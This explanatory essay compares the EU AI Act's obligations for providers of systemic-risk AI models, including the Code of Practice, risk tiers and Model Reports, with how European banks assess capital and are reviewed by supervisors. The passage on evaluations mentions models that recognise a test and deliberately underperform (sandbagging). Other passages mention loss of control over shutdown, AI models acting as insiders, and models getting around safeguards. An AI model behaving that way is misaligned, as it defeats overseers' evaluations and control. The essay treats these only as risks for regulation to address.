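# EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models compared with bank supervisory review

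## What are the two regimes, and why compare them?

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Part of it requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the models' risks and report on them to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. European banks have worked under a similar arrangement for nearly two decades. Each bank assesses its own risks and works out how much capital it needs to withstand them. A public supervisor then reviews that work and decides what the bank must do.

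The likeness is close enough that some writers on AI policy want governments to supervise AI developers as they supervise banks. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on details such as what the firms have to write down, who reads it, and what the readers can do if they object. Bank supervision has a long record on these questions, including failures, while the AI regime has almost none because the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. Any lessons will therefore mostly come from bank supervision and apply to AI.

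### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different products. That is the core of the definition in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online text of the Act, which excludes models still in research or prototyping. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical case. A model becomes what the Act calls an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

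The European Commission also gives a rougher test in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy, and most must also document their models. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are in the systemic-risk class. Providers of systemic-risk models have much heavier duties, and *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, gives two ways for a model to enter that class. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert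 from a scientific panel of independent experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relatively, as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this definition would cover only the current leaders, and a model would leave the class as soon as better ones appeared. The compute threshold makes the rule workable because a provider can count operations before anyone has agreed on how to measure capability. But compute is a proxy, and a developer with better methods can get the same capability from less of it. The Act therefore gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold, which was still 10^25 operations in the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

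### The AI Office, the Code and the Framework

The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models using legal powers that belong to the Commission. This arrangement is unusually centralized. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission fines these providers itself, whereas the EU's data protection law depends on national authorities in 27 countries, whose uneven enforcement has drawn criticism.

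Three layers of text set out what a provider should do, but only the Act is law. It states the duties in general terms. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not specify how much evaluation is enough or when a risk is low enough to accept.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of that. Independent experts drafted it with input from many interested parties. The Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate.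 A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. The duties under the Act are the same for companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance some other way.

Under the Code, each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which sets out how it assesses risks across its models and decides whether they are acceptable. For each model, it also writes a Model Report, which applies the Framework to that model. The signatory sends both to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories state and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. So a good part of the standard a model must meet comes from the company that wants to sell it, although the Code limits that freedom in several ways and the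 AI Office can question the result.

### Who has signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. The list has since become shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission named 21 signatories of the whole Code:

- from the United States, among others, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- from Europe, among others, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias;
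- and AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, Dweve and Open Hippo.

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Meta is not among the 21 signatories, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers. The total is a poor measure of coverage because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies with frontier models, and many of the signatories are much smaller firms. The European Commission makes a more useful statement in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are putting it into practice.

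Christoph calls Meta the most prominent non-signatory and notes that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. It is hard to know this early how differently the two groups will be treated in practice.

### When the duties apply

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market on or after that date. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it received information from providers, and the AI Office held informal exchanges, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how a provider assesses and mitigates risks.

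The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The dialogues continue, and the Commission describes them as the Office's "first tool of choice", with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests within weeks, on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got further questions about their additional duties.

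Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company can therefore have some models under the full regime and others still in transition, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to establish which models are in each group. The distinction matters less every month for frontier models, since the leading models of late 2026 came out well after the cut-off. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (those for use in sensitive areas such as border control) but did not change any of these three dates.

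### What bank capital is for

A bank lends mostly borrowed money. Suppose it has made €100 million of loans, funded by €92 million from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from shareholders, including profits it has kept. The €8 million is its capital. The bank has lent this money out like the rest rather than holding it as a cash reserve, but it doesn't have to repay it to anyone by a fixed date.

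If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose most of their stake and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank can no longer pay everyone it owes, and depositors who suspect this will rush to withdraw their money before others do. More capital lets a bank survive larger losses, but it also spreads the same profit over a larger stake. Shareholders therefore tend to want less capital than the public would, which is the basic reason for regulating capital.

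The rules come from the Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and supervisors, which sorted them into "pillars" in 2004. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital requirement common to all banks. Each bank multiplies its loans and other assets by weights that reflect their riskiness, and its capital must be at least 8 percent of the weighted total. An ordinary loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 percent, and a well-secured mortgage has a much lower one. If a bank has €60 million of loans weighted at 100 percent and €40 million weighted at 50 percent, its risk-weighted assets are €80 million and it needs €6.4 million of capital, plus certain buffers.

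A common formula misses whatever is peculiar to one bank. Take two banks with identical risk-weighted assets, where one lends to thousands of firms all over Europe and the other to hotels along a single coast. Pillar 1 demands the same of both, although one bad summer could ruin the bank that lends to the hotels. The formula also leaves out most of the danger that a rise in interest rates poses to a bank with long-term loans at fixed rates. Pillar 2 is there for such gaps. (There is a Pillar 3 too, which concerns what banks must publish.)

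Under Pillar 2, a bank first assesses all of its material risks, including those that Pillar 1 leaves out, and the capital it needs to cover them. This is the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). The supervisor then examines the ICAAP, along with much else about the bank, in the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP). The supervisor gives the bank a score and issues a decision, which can require it to hold more capital than Pillar 1 requires. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) carries out this review with staff from the national authorities for a little over a hundred of the largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. The national authorities supervise the smaller banks themselves.

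### The design they share

Both regimes assume that the firm knows its own risks best. A bank has the files on its borrowers. An AI developer has the model, its training records, and its test results, often months before anyone outside the company sees any of them. So the firm assesses its risks first, and a public body then checks the assessment.

Public review is needed because firms have a motive to judge themselves leniently. A bank that finds its risks small can pay out more to shareholders, and a developer that finds its model's risks acceptable can release it sooner. Neither has to lie, because both kinds of assessment involve many judgement calls, and settling most of them in the firm's favour is enough. But the reviewer works largely from material that the firm has chosen and written up, which weakens the review. Bank supervisors can at least fall back on Pillar 1, a crude measure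 that doesn't depend on the bank's opinion of itself in the same way. The AI Act has no equivalent measure. Its compute threshold determines which models fall under the heavier duties but doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is, so the Act relies more on the review.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" is central to both fields but has a different meaning in each. In banking, it is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working and seriously damages the rest of the economy. This is usually described as contagion, in which one bank fails, its creditors take losses, depositors at other banks panic, and sound banks fail along with weak ones. A small bank that nobody else depends on can be in serious trouble without posing any systemic risk.

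The European Commission describes systemic risks under the AI Act as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition in *Article 3* ties them to high-impact capabilities and to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These definitions largely leave out the idea of a connected system, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk even if no other model or company is affected.

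The two regimes overlap somewhat, because the Act's definition also requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a flaw in one model that thousands of products rely on looks a bit like contagion. But an ICAAP is mainly about whether the bank itself will survive, which benefits the public because a sound bank pays its depositors and keeps lending. The assessment of an AI model is mainly about harm to other people, and the provider may remain in good financial health despite that harm.

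## What must the provider of a systemic-risk model assess and report?

The provider of a systemic-risk model has four duties that other providers don't have, and the Act sets them out in a single paragraph. Under *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of that testing;
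- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Developers use their own models in-house, sometimes before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't explicitly settle whether these duties cover such use.

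The Code goes further by defining "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else, so a signatory needs grounds for accepting the risks even of a model it runs only inside the company. But the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. A model that is only ever used internally may therefore never have its own report.

### What following the Code proves

A provider that follows the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has good but not conclusive evidence that it complies with the Act. The Code states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under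 Article 55, only a provider that meets such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start from the assumption that it complies.

Commentators often miss this distinction. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and two academic papers, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), all say that the Code gives a presumption of conformity. Yet recital 117 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the same distinction as Article 55. It probably matters little while the Commission is satisfied with a signatory, but in a dispute the Commission could find that a company had broken the Act despite following the Code.

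In practice, signatories face more predictable scrutiny. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It made this commitment in guidelines that the European Commission says are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement. For companies that haven't signed, the Commission judges whether their "alternative adequate means" of compliance are good enough. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour the Commission will want from these companies too.

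The Code is demanding partly because its drafters expected it to apply to only a few companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they warn that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. At many steps, signatories promise to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, and a company can't meet it merely by matching its competitors.

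### Which risks count

Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
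- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Each signatory must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code lists many examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power, and the signatory determines which of them qualify for its model. For example, if a model repeats stereotypes about job applicants, the signatory could exclude that risk by arguing that much weaker models do the same, so the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

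This arrangement was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension during the negotiations between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. The specified risks largely reflect the first view, and fundamental rights appear among them only in the entry on manipulation. Signatories must define risk tiers for every specified risk, but for other risks they may use different criteria where tiers don't suit. The signatory decides whether a risk such as discrimination belongs on the list and, to a large extent, how to judge it.

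### From scenarios to estimates

For each risk on its list, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". The scenarios affect every later step, since a company that has imagined only amateur hackers will test its model with only them in mind.

The signatory then gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as research papers, incident databases, expert interviews and the capabilities of competing models, and evaluates the model itself. The evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. They must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions only tests for behaviours that someone anticipated.

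A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it bad instructions or too few tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). Signatories must therefore try to draw out the most the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario and test it with the kind of tools it will have in real products. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days for this work is appropriate for most risks and methods.

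Next the signatory models the path from the AI model to the harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It can choose the format, and may call a risk "moderate", combine "unlikely" with "high impact", or give ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros. This freedom is understandable, since there is no long record of AI-enabled biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. But two signatories can both meet the requirement with estimates that the AI Office cannot compare.

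At a minimum, a signatory must go through the full process before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the standpoint of an imaginary developer. The draft proposes a lighter test each time effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and another before the developer gives the model new tools.

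Models that add little risk get lighter treatment. A signatory can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (give or take a negligible margin), and there is no other sign of greater risk. The reference model can be one that has already been through the Code's full process. It can also be a model that hasn't, if it was on the market before the Code's publication and the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

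### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The provider writes its own acceptance criteria. For each specified risk, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present level, so that the provider has to consider a more dangerous model before it has one. It must also justify why its way of using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The Code itself sets no tiers, no capability level at which every provider must stop, and no maximum amount of expected harm.

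CSET sees timing as the main safeguard, because companies that have to define their tiers in advance can't adjust their tolerance to suit a model they are eager to release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise lists setting acceptable risk levels in advance among the Code's requirements. This is a real constraint, and CSET reports that in 2025 acceptable-risk thresholds were almost universally undefined across the industry. But it is a limited one, because a signatory may update its Framework at any time if it records what it changed and why, and may approve the Framework as late as two weeks before a model's release. A company could raise a tier shortly before its model reached it, though it would have to give the AI Office its reasons.

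Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they apply the criteria. It has to allow for several kinds of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past;
- people, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards.

The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but one recent result suggests that it shouldn't be small. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) sorts 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and applies them to 18 models. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when based on the worst results instead of the average. A company can therefore make a model look considerably safer by reporting averages from the same evidence. For misuse, the worst case is often the more relevant figure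 because an attacker needs only one weakness.

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

### Safeguards and incidents

The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, monitoring users' prompts and the model's outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The measures a signatory chooses must withstand deliberate attack, given how it distributes the model. This is especially difficult for companies that publish a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing, and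 the company can't recall the copies.

Signatories must also protect a model against theft, since a thief could run it without any of the safeguards. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it aims to stop. These must include insiders (the Code counts AI models themselves as insiders) and outside groups not working for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The requirement doesn't mention state intelligence services, so the goal covers them only if the signatory counts them among the "other expected threat actors". A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because stealing it would gain an attacker little.

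If something goes wrong after release, the signatory reports the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the response. The first report is due within days, and sooner for more serious incidents. A later report adds an analysis of the causes. Signatories have to collect much of this information continuously, because the records may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. According to the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

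### When outsiders must test the model

In principle, both the signatory company's own staff and external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, know the field and have experience testing models. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked, not what the model could do without it.

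A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The second is when the signatory searched early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain their absence in the Model Report.

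The second exception is hard to avoid in a field with few qualified testers, but it could become a loophole. The signatory judges who is qualified, and it may get few applications if it offers unattractive terms. Outsiders who do test the model have no veto. The signatory chooses them, and it only has to explain that choice and describe whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This evaluation may be the stronger check, because the evaluators can report to the public as well as to the company.

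### The Framework and the Model Report

In its Framework, the signatory must give:

- an overview of how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, including the points at which it runs lighter tests;
- its risk tiers and other acceptance criteria, with reasons, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
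- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed;
- who is responsible for what, and how it will update the document.

Some companies had similar documents before the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows much the same order of identifying a risk, assessing it, mitigating it, assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. Its counterparts to the Code's tiers are "critical capability levels" and "tracked capability levels".

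The Model Report is more specific. It must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company built it and expects people to use it, and which principles it is meant to follow;
- a detailed justification for accepting its risks, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed;
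- the results of the risk analysis and the evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards, their limitations, and a comparison of the risks with and without them;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider picture of risk, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read.

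The random samples let the AI Office see some of what the model did, not only the company's account of it. The conditions for failure are probably even more useful. A company that accepts a risk because its filters block dangerous requests must consider what would show that the filters no longer work. If one of its conditions comes true, it has to revise the report. But the company also writes this list, and it would be hard to hold the company to a vague condition such as "a significant change in the threat environment".

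The AI Office gets both documents without redactions, except those that national security laws require in a Model Report. Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they don't have to publish any for models that are similarly safe or safer. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders with little to examine. With so little published, the quality of a company's justification depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads it.

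### An example: a model with rising cyber capability

Companies find it difficult to set tiers for cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two reasons in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). New vulnerabilities constantly appear while others get fixed, so a capability that is advanced today may be routine later. Defenders also use the same capabilities as attackers, so restricting one group also affects the other.

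In METR's example, a company uses two cyber tiers. A model reaches tier 1 when it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a typical human expert 8 hours. It reaches tier 2 when it can do the same with challenges that would take 40 hours. METR stresses that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or their safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be sufficient. The numbers date from 2025, and a leading developer would probably also need a higher tier by now.

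At tier 1, METR's hypothetical developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitors for criminal use and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. At tier 2, it gives those functions only to highly vetted users, caps their usage and monitors all use in real time. It must also have strong enough security to stop sophisticated state-level attackers from stealing the model.

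The company's current model scores 12 hours, so it is in tier 1. A stronger model is nearly ready. The 12-hour score and the numbers below are invented.

In the scenario, a criminal gang with little expertise uses the model to break into dozens of hospitals over several days, then locks their records and demands a ransom. The company therefore needs to test the model on long attacks with many steps, not just on isolated puzzles.

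In the evaluation, the company's own testers get a result of 26 hours, while an outside evaluator with better tools gets 32 hours. The company uses the higher figure because a real attacker might also have good tools.

**The estimate.** With only the tier 1 safeguards, the company rates such an attack as "possible" and its impact as "high".

The model's score of 32 hours is below tier 2. But after the previous release, outsiders got results from that model about 30 percent higher than the company's tests had shown. The company therefore adds a 30 percent safety margin, which raises the new score to 41.6 hours, and treats the model as tier 2.

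Under its own criteria, the company can't release this model with tier 1 safeguards, so it holds the model back. It plans to send ordinary customers' advanced cyber requests to the older model and reserve the new model's full abilities for vetted security firms. Testers find a way around this arrangement, the company fixes the flaw, and the testers try again.

Security is a bigger problem. In METR's version, the stronger protection against theft must be in place before development of a tier 2 model begins. This company reached tier 2 a year earlier than it expected, so it has already missed that deadline. Such mistakes are why the Framework has to include forecasts of when the company will pass its next tier. The company delays the release until the protection is in place, repeats the assessment, lowers its estimate from "possible" to "unlikely" and finds the risk acceptable under its criteria.

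The provider then has to explain all this in the Model Report and state the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. Sensible conditions would be that someone finds a reliable way to bypass the routing, a vetted customer resells access, or new tools raise the model's performance well above its tested score.

With a safety margin of 20 percent, the adjusted score would have been 38.4 hours, and the company could have released the same model under tier 1 safeguards. A tier 2 threshold of 50 hours would have had the same effect. The Code does not prohibit either choice outright, but the company would have had to justify its choice to the AI Office, and a 20 percent margin would be hard to defend when the company's last assessment was off by 30 percent.

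## What must a bank assess, and how does its supervisor judge it?

A bank makes similar choices in its internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). It decides which risks matter, how severe a recession to prepare for and how far to trust its own models, and each decision changes how much capital it seems to need.

Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on bank supervision, requires every bank to have "sound, effective and comprehensive" ways of working out how much capital it needs for the risks it faces or might face, what types of capital it needs, and where in the group the capital should sit. The bank must do this continuously and review its methods regularly. A recent amendment also requires banks to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks over the short, medium and long term.

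Article 73 doesn't prescribe a method. In 2018 the ECB published a guide to the ICAAP that sets out what it expects from the large banks it supervises. The guide isn't law, and a bank may choose its own methods if it can persuade the supervisor that they are sound.

### The risk inventory

At least once a year, the bank lists the risks in all its businesses and subsidiaries and decides which are material. The ECB wants the bank to list risks before taking any safeguards into account. Otherwise, a bank that had insured a portfolio of loans might leave those loans off the list and never consider what would happen if the insurer failed.

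Pillar 1 covers credit risk (borrowers don't repay), market risk (traded assets lose value) and operational risk (fraud, lawsuits, broken computer systems). The inventory must also cover other risks, which might include heavy lending to one industry, interest rate risk or a shortfall in the staff pension fund. For each material risk, the bank either sets capital aside or explains why it doesn't.

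Capital is the wrong protection against some risks. Even a bank that owns more than it owes can run out of cash if depositors want their money this week and its loans run for twenty years. Banks assess this risk in parallel, through the internal liquidity adequacy assessment process (ILAAP).

### Two ways of asking whether capital is enough

The ECB expects a bank to examine its capital from two perspectives, which it calls normative and economic.

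In the normative perspective, the bank checks whether it would keep meeting its regulatory requirements. It projects its profits, losses and capital over at least three years, for the future it expects and for several bad scenarios. In a bad scenario it may use up its buffers, which exist for that purpose, but it should stay above its Pillar 1 minimum plus its Pillar 2 requirement.

In the economic perspective, the bank estimates how much value it could lose across all its material risks, usually over one year, and compares that with its current capital. It does this largely without relying on accounting rules. The ECB expects these estimates to be about as cautious as the internal models that banks may use under Pillar 1. For credit risk, those models are designed to estimate a loss that a bank would exceed in only one year out of a thousand.

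Suppose a bank pays €1 billion for ten-year government bonds with 1 percent interest, and market rates then rise to 3.5 percent. A buyer would now pay only about €800 million for the bonds. If the bank intends to keep them until they mature, its accounts can still show €1 billion, and its capital ratio doesn't change. Under the economic perspective, the bank counts the €200 million loss immediately, which matters because it may have to sell the bonds if it suddenly needs cash.

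No bank has a thousand years of data, so its estimate of a "one in a thousand" loss depends heavily on assumptions about how rare disasters behave. The ECB therefore expects people who didn't build a model to validate it. Banks also often reduce their estimate of the capital they need to reflect diversification, because their risks are unlikely to strike all at once. The ECB is wary of this deduction. It is reasonable in principle but hard to verify, and risks that look unrelated in normal years tend to cause losses together in a crisis. A bank may show the deduction in its ICAAP, but supervisors disregard deductions between types of risk when they set capital requirements.

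### Stress scenarios and the signed statement

The bank designs stress scenarios around its own weak points. For example, a bank that lends to exporters might study a trade war, and a mortgage bank might study a fall in house prices. The scenarios should be plausible but as severe as a real crisis. The bank also runs reverse stress tests, which start by assuming that it has failed or breached its requirements and work backwards to what could cause this.

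Finally, the bank's management body (roughly, its board) makes a capital adequacy statement, signed on its behalf, in which it says whether it considers the bank's capital adequate and gives its main reasons. The ECB looks for evidence in the statement that the board understands what drives the result and where the weaknesses are. The signature makes it harder for directors to say later that the capital figures were a technical matter for someone else.

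### The four things a supervisor examines

Supervisors across the EU carry out the SREP under common guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency. The latest version, *Guidelines (revised) on common procedures and methodologies for the supervisory review*, is dated 26 June 2026. The ICAAP is one of many sources for the SREP, which draws on everything the supervisor learns about a bank, including from inspections at its offices.

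Supervisors look first at the business model. They ask whether the bank can make money now and whether its plans will let it continue to do so. A bank with plenty of capital can still be in slow decline, and an unprofitable bank may be tempted to take bigger risks. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* reports that profits were strong, but supervisors scored banks cautiously because interest income was slowing and some banks were carrying out their strategies badly.

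The next element is governance and controls, which covers the board, pay, risk culture, the staff who check the risk-takers, and the bank's ability to produce accurate figures about its risks. Supervisors also review the ICAAP and ILAAP as part of this element. Under the EBA guidelines, they judge whether each process is sound, effective and comprehensive, and whether its estimates are reliable enough to help them decide how much capital or liquidity the bank needs. If the ICAAP is weak, the supervisor therefore has a lower opinion of the bank's management and less reason to accept the bank's numbers.

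Governance is a persistent problem. In 2025 the ECB found some improvement, but scores remained worse than average. It found weaknesses in how boards work and in how banks collect and report data on risk. A bank whose subsidiaries record the same borrower under different names may not know how much it has lent to that borrower.

Supervisors next assess risks to capital, which are credit, market and operational risk, and the effect of changing interest rates on loans and deposits. For each risk, they consider both how exposed the bank is and how well it manages the exposure. A bank that manages a risky loan book carefully can therefore score no worse than one that neglects a safer loan book. Interest rate risk produced the most score changes in 2025, partly because inspectors had visited banks specifically to examine it.

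The last element, liquidity and funding risk, covers whether the bank could pay what it owes in the coming weeks and whether its sources of money are stable. One common measure divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the money likely to flow out during 30 days of stress. The result must be at least 100 percent. The banks the ECB supervises had a combined ratio of 158 percent in mid-2025, and the ECB imposed specific liquidity requirements on only four of them.

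### The score

Supervisors score each element from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. The overall score reflects the risk to the bank's viability. The ECB adds pluses and minuses to the 2s and 3s, such as 2- or 3+.

The EBA guidelines list considerations for each score but warn supervisors against applying them mechanically. Supervisors have to judge how a bank's strengths and weaknesses interact. This lets them recognise a danger that isn't on the list, but two competent teams could score the same bank differently.

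In the 2025 cycle, the ECB scored 105 banks. The average score improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5, the best result since 2016. Three quarters of banks kept their score from the year before, 19 percent improved and 6 percent got worse. Banks that improved had usually done better on several elements, while those that got worse typically had trouble in just one. About a quarter of banks were in the weakest categories, from 3 to 4.

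No bank received the top score of 1 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Perhaps no large bank is that safe, or perhaps supervisors see little benefit in giving it to a bank that might later get into trouble and make them look wrong. The EBA seems to regard scores that cluster together as a general problem, since its guidelines encourage supervisors to use the full range.

### From the score to a capital requirement

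To set the Pillar 2 requirement, supervisors assess the bank's risks one by one. They compare the bank's estimate of each risk with their own benchmarks and with similar banks, and decide how much capital that risk needs beyond the Pillar 1 amount. They can't use the Pillar 2 requirement to reduce the Pillar 1 amount. If a bank estimates with its own model that its loans are safer than the common formula implies, it still has to hold the capital the formula requires.

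A supervisor can also use the requirement to push a bank to change its behaviour. The ECB had long worried about loans to companies already deep in debt. In 2025 it judged that six banks had made too little progress in managing such loans, and it raised their requirements by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

As under Pillar 1, a bank must normally meet at least 56.25 percent of its Pillar 2 requirement with Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which is the shareholders' stake in the bank. The rest can include certain long-term debts whose holders take losses if the bank gets into serious trouble.

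The supervisor also sets Pillar 2 guidance, an extra amount of CET1 that it wants the bank to hold on top of the binding requirements so that the bank can get through a severe recession without breaching them. Guidance depends mainly on stress tests that supervisors run with a common scenario, so a bank can't get a low figure by assuming a mild recession. The ECB places each bank in a band according to how far its capital falls in the test, then uses judgement to choose the figure. Average guidance fell from 1.3 percent of risk-weighted assets for 2025 to 1.1 percent for 2026. The ECB explains that banks had projected larger losses in the 2025 stress test, but high profits absorbed most of them.

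Supervisory guidance on capital isn't legally binding. A bank whose capital falls below the guidance can expect its supervisor to watch it more closely and demand a plan, whereas a bank that doesn't fully meet its buffer requirements faces automatic limits on dividends.

Some banks must also meet a requirement based on the leverage ratio, which compares capital with everything the bank owns or has lent, without risk weights. This guards against errors in the weights. Otherwise, a bank that holds only assets with very low weights could grow very large with very little capital.

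### Qualitative measures

Supervisors use qualitative measures to make a bank fix specific problems that more capital won't solve, such as a faulty database or an ineffective board. For example, they might require the bank to improve the stress tests in its ICAAP, recruit directors who understand technology, or check borrowers' finances before renewing a loan.

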